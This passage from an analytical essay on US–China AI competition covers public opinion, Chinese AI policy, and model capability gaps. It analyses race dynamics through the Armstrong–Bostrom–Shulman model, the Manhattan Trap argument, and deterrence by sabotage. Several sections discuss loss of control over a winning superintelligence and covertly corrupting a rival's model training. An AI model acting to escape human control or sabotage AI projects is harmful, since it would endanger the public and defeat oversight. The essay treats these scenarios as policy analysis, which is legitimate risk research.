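None of these polls specified how long the delay would be or how much of its lead the country would lose. A voter might accept three weeks of testing but reject three years. Pollsters could randomly assign people different lengths of delay and find the point at which most stop supporting a rule. That would be much more useful to a legislator than another poll on whether voters prefer safety to speed.

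Competition with China may have more influence on whom people trust to run AI. When RAND asked who should manage and operate increasingly capable systems, the most common answer was "none of the above." More than half of those who chose an option picked a multinational or public-private partnership. With each additional point of concern about a Chinese lead (on the 0-to-10 scale), the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" rose by about 14 percent, and the odds of choosing private firms rose by about 11 percent. Concern about China had no clear relation to support for multinational partnerships.

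Most Americans want the United States to develop AI with other countries. In the Gallup survey, 42 percent preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent preferred working with a few close allies, and 14 percent wanted the United States to work independently. These preferences are closer to Amodei's coalition of democracies than to a purely American race. But people who favor working with allies may still want to exclude China, so the survey does not show that they want the two rivals to cooperate.

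### Experiments in other countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

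Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was about four times as large as the preferences for government control and for international rules. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety. People in China also favored safety, but by a margin small enough that it could have been due to chance.

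Lundgren and Tallberg asked people separately about AI in workplaces, policing and war. Respondents preferred safety about as strongly in war as in the other two areas, and their preference for international rules was stronger in war. This is evidence against the idea that people accept more risk when national security is involved. However, the experiment did not tell people that a rival would gain if their own country chose safety. Innovation is also broader than a lead over an adversary, and less threatening to give up.

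Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and respondents in China, the other leading AI power, preferred national ones. People in the other five countries preferred international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to trade and environmental politics, where people's views often reflect their country's competitive position. Americans and Chinese may see each other as rivals. They may also realize that their governments can do more on their own than Brazil's or South Africa's can.

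There is also some evidence that rivalry makes people more willing to bear economic costs. Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, studied the public in Britain, Taiwan and Israel. In Britain, people preferred to buy technology from friendly countries. In Taiwan, whose chip industry makes other countries dependent on it, Singer studied how people weigh the costs of keeping that advantage, and concluded that competition with an adversary over technology increases their willingness to bear economic costs. In Israel, people still responded to threats with hawkish views after a missile defense system had made them much safer.

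Singer's findings suggest that an appeal to national rivalry can be more effective than the 2018 American experiment implies. But Taiwan's rival claims the island as its own territory, so the threat is much more immediate there than it is for an American reading about AI. The sacrifices also differ. Someone might pay more for a phone to keep advanced chips from an adversary and still refuse to accept less testing of AI. The public in one country could therefore strongly support both the restrictions on chip sales and safety rules.

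### What researchers have not tested

People in the 2018 experiment read a few sentences and answered questions in the same survey. Americans have now heard about a race with China for years, from presidents, executives and advertisements. Repetition may make the claim seem more credible, or people may tire of it and stop listening. Researchers could test this by sending randomly chosen people different news stories about AI every week for several months, and asking for their views during the experiment and some time after it. Comparing polls from different years can't show which happens, because the technology and relations with China changed at the same time as the messages.

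No published experiment appears to have tested whether the race narrative changes what AI developers do. The surveys of engineers mostly asked about military work. Developers know more about AI than most voters and can profit from a race, so their reactions could be different from the public's. An experiment could test whether reading about a Chinese breakthrough makes developers quicker to approve the release of a model with an unresolved safety problem. This would be a better test than only asking them whether they agree with a policy.

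Officials are harder to recruit for studies, and results from the public may not predict how officials behave. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. Most of these people are not officials, but most officials come from this group, and officials hear far more about competition with China than other people do. Officials' views can also prevail over the public's. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the order that kept the government's review of frontier models voluntary. Eight days later, the AI Policy Institute began the poll in which voters preferred a required review by almost three to one.

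## National duty and AI development in China

Chinese officials want their country to lead in AI, and some Chinese scientists describe their work as a service to the nation. But officials have mostly asked developers to make the economy more productive and less dependent on foreign technology. Developers can do both without trying to build AGI first, although Americans who argue for a race with China usually assume that China is already in one.

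### What the government has asked for

In 2017, China's State Council published a plan that alarmed the US government. The council called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of competition between nations. It wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. It also wanted the armed forces to benefit from civilian research, and it asked for laws and ethical rules on AI.

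Later plans focus on using AI. The State Council's AI+ initiative aims to have industry, hospitals, schools and government offices adopt it. Guidance issued in August 2025 set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027. Transformer points out that the AI+ blueprint never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and address demographic problems. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government committed only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence."

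The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence," which may suggest a technology with many uses rather than a machine that matches people at nearly everything. In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's top economic planners compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country gains much more from wiring every factory than from having electricity a few months before its rivals.

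Public plans are imperfect evidence of what a government is doing. Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements. Readers can also underestimate what a government is doing, since it could pay for an AGI project without mentioning it in a plan.

The other priority is self-reliance. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should develop AI through its own efforts and direct it toward practical applications. A year later, DeepSeek released V4, a model that reportedly works closely with chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon (Zhang 2026). The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* cites an estimate that Chinese chipmakers hold 41 percent of China's AI chip market.

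Self-reliance can conflict with speed. Trump said that Chinese officials had kept companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chip because "they want to develop their own," according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would probably have taken every good chip it could get. Beijing's choice makes more sense if it expects a long competition and doesn't want to depend on a supplier its rival controls.

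Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy also suits China's circumstances. The country has strong industry, plenty of sector-specific data and many mid-level engineers, but fewer advanced chips and less capital than the United States. Chinese policy may therefore reflect necessity as much as any view about AGI, and could change if advanced chips became plentiful.

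### What founders and scientists say about their motives

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2023 that his main motive was curiosity about what AI could do. In a second interview in July 2024, he said that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, that China could not remain a follower in AI forever, and that as China grew richer it should contribute to technology instead of free-riding on other countries' inventions.

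Karp also accuses people of free-riding, but he means engineers who rely on an army without helping it. Liang thinks China owes something to researchers in other countries, a form of national pride that doesn't require any other country to lose. DeepSeek gives its models away.

Zhu Songchun is closer to the American advocates of a race. He left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020 and now runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023, as a member of China's national political advisory body, he proposed giving AGI the same importance as "two bombs, one satellite," the Mao-era program that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. Yet Zhu doubts that training ever-larger language models can lead to AGI. He thinks AGI must be embodied, or able to act in the physical world. If the government took his advice, it might spend more on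 robots than on the giant data centers that Americans watch for.

Andrew Yao, the only winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize) in China, shares Zhu's view that AGI must be embodied. He gave up a chair at Princeton in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and later gave up his American citizenship. Both choices were sacrifices, so they are good evidence of his attachment to China. Yao has also joined Western scientists in calling for international limits on dangerous AI, so he evidently doesn't want China to win the AI race regardless of the risks.

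Tang Jie, a founder of the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), has said that developers should make the most advanced AI as widely available as possible. In June 2026 he also told Elon Musk on social media that Z.ai could match Anthropic's Fable model before the first quarter of 2027, according to *Chinese AI startup Z.ai narrows gap with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Chen and Soni, 2026).

Patriotic statements are even weaker evidence of motive in China than in the United States, because a Chinese founder who seemed indifferent to the national interest could lose the government's support or face worse consequences. Liang had less to gain by telling a reporter that he was curious, so that remark is probably better evidence of his motives than his later ones about China's place in the world.

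Where researchers choose to live is better evidence, and it suggests that duty to China has limited influence on those who have left. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to a study Qian cites. Qian also says that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do. Returning for that salary would be a real sacrifice, but the best-known returnees are poor examples because Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI and Yao Shunyu became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Those who stayed in America may also feel loyal to China but prefer laboratories with more chips.

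### Limits on leaving the country

Since 2025, the Chinese government has made it harder for AI developers to choose where they work. In March of that year, officials reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their foreign travel. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported in May 2026 that leading staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission to go abroad. China has long restricted nuclear scientists and executives of state companies in this way, but rarely people at private firms. When choosing whom to restrict, officials consider how important they think a person is to the country, as well as the person's seniority and employer.

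The restrictions widened in September. New rules allowed officials to stop people from leaving China if they might endanger "industrial or technological security," according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips.

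The Chinese government has restricted companies much as it has restricted individuals. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Chinese officials reportedly barred two of its founders from leaving the country during an investigation, and blocked the sale in April 2026. Zhang reads the decision as a warning to Chinese entrepreneurs that they can no longer freely combine Chinese talent with American money.

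These limits make it harder to tell duty from compulsion. An engineer who stays at DeepSeek may want to serve China, may like the work, or may not be allowed to leave. The limits could also drive away the people they are meant to keep. According to the Straits Times, engineers who want international careers may now go abroad earlier, before they are important enough to restrict. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China had done well at bringing talent home, but that these moves "might be one way journeys."

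The American government has mostly tried to keep its technology from foreigners, while the Chinese government has also restricted its own citizens. Both treat a researcher's knowledge as belonging partly to the nation.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction," Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge examines the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to dominate the world permanently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he calls it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. However, he disputes that China is acting on this idea.

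In their essay *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke write that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably inadequate to reach it. They add that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan Project for it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Transformer also reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's compute, which a serious state project to build AGI on the American model would require.

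In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare."

The strongest evidence that China is racing to build AGI comes from its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. In 2025, Alibaba also promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. A company that buys data centers on this scale could make progress toward AGI whether or not the Communist Party cares about AGI.

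@IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* also describes state support for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, including through a fund of about $8 billion. The fund is less than 3 percent of the $285.9 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The comparison is rough, because China has other state funds and its published investment figures probably leave out much of the government's spending. But this uncounted spending would have to be enormous to close the gap.

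*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) estimated from procurement records that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. Their uses included intelligence analysis, maintenance and target recognition. These uses could make China more dangerous in a war over Taiwan, but none of them requires AGI. Military spending is therefore good evidence of an arms competition but weak evidence of a race to AGI.

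The travel limits on AI engineers are harder to interpret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that neither the United States nor China has yet adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China's travel limits are a step in that direction, since it once restricted only nuclear scientists and state employees in this way. But a government that saw AI only as a valuable industry would also want to stop American companies from hiring away its best people.

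Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sheehan seem to be right about the government's policy as far as outsiders can see it, though much of their evidence dates from 2025 and early 2026. AI has advanced quickly since then, and Chinese leaders may have changed their minds. "Almost entirely" is also a little strong, since Zhu called for a national AGI program independently of Silicon Valley. His proposal shows that the idea exists in China, but there is no sign the government adopted it.

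Even if the Communist Party isn't racing and there is no government program to build AGI, Chinese companies could reach it soon after American ones. Americans who worry about Chinese AGI therefore have reason to care how far behind those companies are.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In early December 2026, the best Chinese models were probably three to nine months behind the best public American ones. The three-month figure comes from the engineer Sebastian Raschka, as reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Raschka tracks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and checks when a closed model first scored at least as well. On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

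The high end comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November. It put the September gap at three to six months and suggested that it could grow to nine, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and American companies had made their models harder to copy. It also cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That is close to the average gap since 2023, which Epoch AI put at seven months, with a minimum of four.

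Other reports make the gap look almost closed. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* described a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's scored 83.4. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily, presented the same 3 percent as the smallest gap on record.

Percentages like this provide little information, because they depend on how the test awards points. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes two indexes that include both Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. On one, Fable scores 65 and Kimi 47, which puts the Chinese model 28 percent behind. On the other, Fable scores 368 and Kimi 337, a difference of 8 percent. Measuring the gap in months avoids this problem, but the result still depends on which test is used.

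Chinese models tend to do better on tests whose questions are public. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis that put them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, possibly because their developers had unintentionally trained them on material resembling the public questions. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged the overall abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

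Qian points out that Americans have never said how large a lead would be enough. Chinese models have been months behind for years, yet Americans keep saying that China is catching up or about to win. If no lead would reassure them, better measurements of the gap won't settle the argument.

### Safety rules and the people who argue for them

China's government regulates AI more than American critics of regulation often suggest. It has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023. The Wire China also describes a 2024 Party resolution that proposed a system for overseeing AI security, and work on a general AI law. In February 2025, leading Chinese AI scientists and policy experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, with government support, as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes.

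Some of these rules protect the Communist Party as well as the public. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and regulators also use their powers to make chatbots avoid sensitive political topics. The number of Chinese AI rules therefore doesn't prove concern about losing control of AI. Z.ai's conduct is more specific evidence that some developers take severe risks seriously. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model might help hackers. Z.ai lost some time by doing this, in a market where developers compete by giving models away quickly.

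Chinese safety researchers can appeal to the national interest much as American ones do, by arguing that a country gains nothing from AI it can't control. In Beijing in 2024, Yao and other Chinese scientists joined Western colleagues in proposing limits on AI systems, including that none should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Governments have made this cooperation harder. The international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist.

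The American AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, just as Chinese and foreign experts were gathering in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. Samm Sacks of New America, who was there, told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

This is one person's remark, relayed by an American critic of the race narrative. It is believable, because American advocates of safety rules often hear that China won't slow down, and their Chinese counterparts would now hear the same about the United States. But Chinese officials remained interested in safety after the plan. Within days, Premier Li Qiang announced a Chinese plan for AI governance that called for global solidarity in keeping AI safe and controllable. That September, Chinese regulators published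 a new version of their national AI safety framework, which lists loss of control among the risks.

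## Whether treating AI as a national race makes the race more dangerous

A race to build powerful AI could end in an accident, if developers skip precautions to save time, or in a war, if one country attacks to stop another from winning. Critics of describing AI development as a national race think the description makes both more likely. Its defenders answer that the rivalry exists however people describe it, and that denying it wouldn't make a country safer.

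### How dislike of a rival reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

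Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the result is worth 1 − e to a losing team, where e is that team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It then compares two payoffs:

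- If it undercuts the leader, it can expect about s − Δ, the chance that its own AI works.
- If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times what that is worth to the follower.

The follower gains by undercutting if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = min(1, Δ/e), the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to undercut it.

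| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

With a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.4 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent, even though neither team's ability to build AI has changed. A bigger lead makes the leader safer, as Aschenbrenner argues, but if a national campaign doubled both the lead and the enmity, the chance of disaster would stay the same.

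The danger here comes from the follower's enmity. The leader cuts precautions because of what the follower might do to stop it from winning, and would cut them even if it bore the follower no ill will. If the United States leads, the danger depends on how much Chinese developers and officials would dislike a safe American win. American talk of "global dominance" or an "eternal 1991" plausibly makes them dislike it more, and a promise to share the benefits would make them dislike it less if they believed it, though nobody has measured either effect.

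Enmity with China could matter even though the leading American companies' closest competitors are other American companies. If enmity varied between rivals, a distant rival could affect safety more than a close one. An American competitor 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.1 would let the leader take every precaution, a safety level of 1. A Chinese competitor 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1 would reduce the leader's safety level to 0.3.

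Adding teams also makes the race more dangerous. If teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 42 percent with two teams and 67 percent with five. Raising enmity between two teams from 0.5 to 1 increases the danger about as much as adding three more teams. An appeal to the national interest could therefore make the race safer if it persuaded American companies to merge their projects. So far, companies have used such appeals mostly to ask for contracts and lighter rules.

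The model is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size. Every team in it builds AI, and none can wait or make an agreement. Every precaution slows a team down, although in reality some, such as protecting models from theft, can preserve a lead. The model also assumes the race has a definite end and leaves out war.

### The security dilemma

Unlike the teams in the model, governments have to guess what their rivals want. In a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed in 1978, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which takes similar steps. The first state then sees the response as proof that it was right to worry. This can happen even if neither state wants a conflict.

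A rival's AI program is especially easy to misread. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes opposing views on whether speed is dangerous. But Sarah Kreps, who favors speed, accepts that AI makes the security dilemma worse. Progress in AI is hidden in data, code and private computing clusters, so it is harder to observe than missile silos, which satellites can count. Its purpose is also ambiguous, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own systems or break into someone else's. Amodei wants "robust military superiority" to protect democracies, but that aim would give a Chinese general little reason to feel less threatened.

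*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race to superintelligence if the race narrative becomes widely accepted, whether or not it is racing now. Washington's actions probably influence Chinese leaders more than its words do, since they had to respond to the 2022 chip controls however Washington described them. But words have sometimes mattered, as when Lutnick's "addicted" remark apparently led Chinese officials to discourage purchases of the H20.

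### The Manhattan Trap

A month after the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued in reply that the assumptions behind such a race are also reasons against it. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume governments are rational and well informed and care most about their own survival.

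Chinese leaders who shared these assumptions would see an American project as a threat to their country's existence, and might attack it or steal its results. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons this might not happen and find a problem with each. China might not realize what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to beat. The United States might keep the project secret, but its data centers and electricity use would reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that neither country had time for safety.

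The same assumptions make losing control of the AI more dangerous, because a system that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's too. They also make losing control more likely, because a lead would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of a project meant to defend democracy would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States, which could make a coup much easier.

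Katzke and Futerman think that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other did. An advocate of racing might reply that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is greater than 1/9.

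This result depends heavily on how much a country values racing while its rival holds back. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, the country would hold back only if it thought its rival would probably do the same. If it were worth more than 10, the country would race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman can keep the value low because they assume that governments want survival rather than supremacy. A government that wants "global dominance" for its own sake could turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

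Katzke and Futerman's argument also doesn't apply to many supporters of competition. Prasad and Welch want the United States to lead mainly because they expect AI to help its economy grow, and their case doesn't depend on superintelligence being decisive. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general advantage in technology without racing to superintelligence.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper by Matthew Rendall and two co-authors, describes three dangers. The first is that the United States could provoke a race and lose it, which people who appeal to patriotism seldom discuss. The second is war. Governments under pressure might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, or overestimate their own strength because a rival had secretly compromised their computers. The third is that nobody would control the winning AI.

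Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a government would start a war to stop a rival's project. They think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Their disbelief makes a preventive attack less likely, but it also makes them less careful about losing control. Aschenbrenner's plan for a comfortable American lead assumes that China would understand the technology well enough to accept a settlement but would not attack before the United States was ready to offer one.

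### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also reject an American Manhattan Project, even though Schmidt had chaired NSCAI and Wang had paid for the "AI War" advertisement that January. They argue that satellites would easily detect the project, that many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals, and that China would respond before it succeeded.

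Hendrycks and colleagues think the two countries already deter each other, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A country that saw its rival approaching superintelligence could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its models' training, disable its cooling or power, and as a last resort bomb its data centers. Expecting this, neither country would try to dominate the other. To keep sabotage from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to state in advance how they would respond to a threatening project. They also propose building data centers far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, perhaps using AI systems that reveal only whether a site follows the rules.

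Governments don't have to trust each other for this kind of deterrence to work, but they do need good intelligence about each other's AI projects. Companies train frontier models in data centers that can also serve ordinary customers, so a government could mistake a commercial expansion for a bid for superintelligence. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that the victim of covert sabotage might not know whom to blame, which weakens any threat to retaliate. The race narrative makes the scheme less stable, because the more hostile each government believes the other to be, the less evidence it will want before it attacks.

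Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, has become more worried about superintelligence itself. In a November 2026 essay, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### The case for competing anyway

The United States and China were rivals over Taiwan, trade and military power before anyone talked about an AI race, and they would still be rivals if everyone stopped talking about one. In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models and that an American lead was the best defense (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He may be wrong about the best defense, but if the attacks are real, they won't stop because people no longer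 call AI development a national race.

Other countries may also decline to match one country's restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary pause would last, because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that a pause would be meant to prevent. Even Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which holding back would be a mistake. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, but sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, with results just as bad for Americans. A government that cared only about its own country's survival would go ahead, though humanity as a whole might well prefer that it didn't.

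Kreps argues that going faster could make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and that going slowly prolongs it. She hopes AGI would then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new sanction. But her argument assumes that governments can see enough of each other's progress to know roughly where they stand, and a race gives them reasons to hide that progress. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

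Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes kept finished models unreleased for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically got days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of this change. The rest of the change is good evidence that competition reduces caution. But the competition was mostly between American companies, and it might continue even without talk of a race with China.

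The model by Armstrong and colleagues also suggests that openness about capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two teams, capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent when the teams know each other's capabilities and 50 percent when neither team knows even its own. A team that knows it is close behind has more reason to take risks. Kreps worries about wars that begin by mistake, which the model leaves out, so both could be right. Governments might do best to tell each other about accidents and precautions but say less about how capable their AI systems are.

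### What the Cold War suggests

A race can continue after the belief that started it turns out to be false. The Manhattan Project began as a race against a German atomic bomb. By 1942 Germany had given up trying to build one in time for the war, and American investigators found evidence of this in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project because his reason for joining no longer applied, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

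Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when John F. Kennedy and many others warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By September 1961, satellite photographs had convinced American intelligence agencies that the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen long-range missile launchers. The gap favored the United States, but Kennedy, by then president, went ahead with a large buildup. That October, a senior Pentagon official publicly announced American superiority. Some historians think this humiliation helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

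Americans can overestimate China's lead in AI or their own. Many more of them believe China is ahead than believe the United States is. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead by at least a year, while most estimates put its lead at three to nine months. If the missile gap is a guide, false alarm about a rival's lead can cause an unnecessary buildup, and boasting about one's own lead can provoke the rival.

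Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. He later said that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. In the model's terms, his enmity toward Nazi Germany was below 1. People who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War expressed an enmity above 1, since they preferred destruction to a communist victory. This suggests that hostility between nations can make people accept much more risk, although a slogan is weaker evidence of that than a policy would be.

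Biological weapons provide the strongest historical evidence for distrusting a rival's restraint. The United States renounced them in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program. Anyone who proposes that the United States should slow AI development and rely on China to follow has to explain why China would not do what the Soviet Union did.

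A clear lead didn't bring a settlement either. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 it offered to place atomic energy under international control, on terms that would have let it keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused and built its own, with the help of spies in the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner hopes that an American lead in superintelligence would persuade China to accept such an offer. He could reply that superintelligence would give the United States much more power than a handful of bombs did, but that power is also why China might try to prevent the lead.

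The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them both. They set up a hotline, and in 1972 they limited missile defenses so that neither would be tempted to strike first. The United States also shared information about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share methods for controlling AI in the same way, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. This requires less trust than a treaty, because the country that shares a method is safer if its rival uses it. But some of these methods might also help a rival build a more useful model.

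### The talks of September and November 2026

When Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

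Neither Xi nor Trump offered to slow AI development. Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control." Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterward, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would keep its large lead over China.

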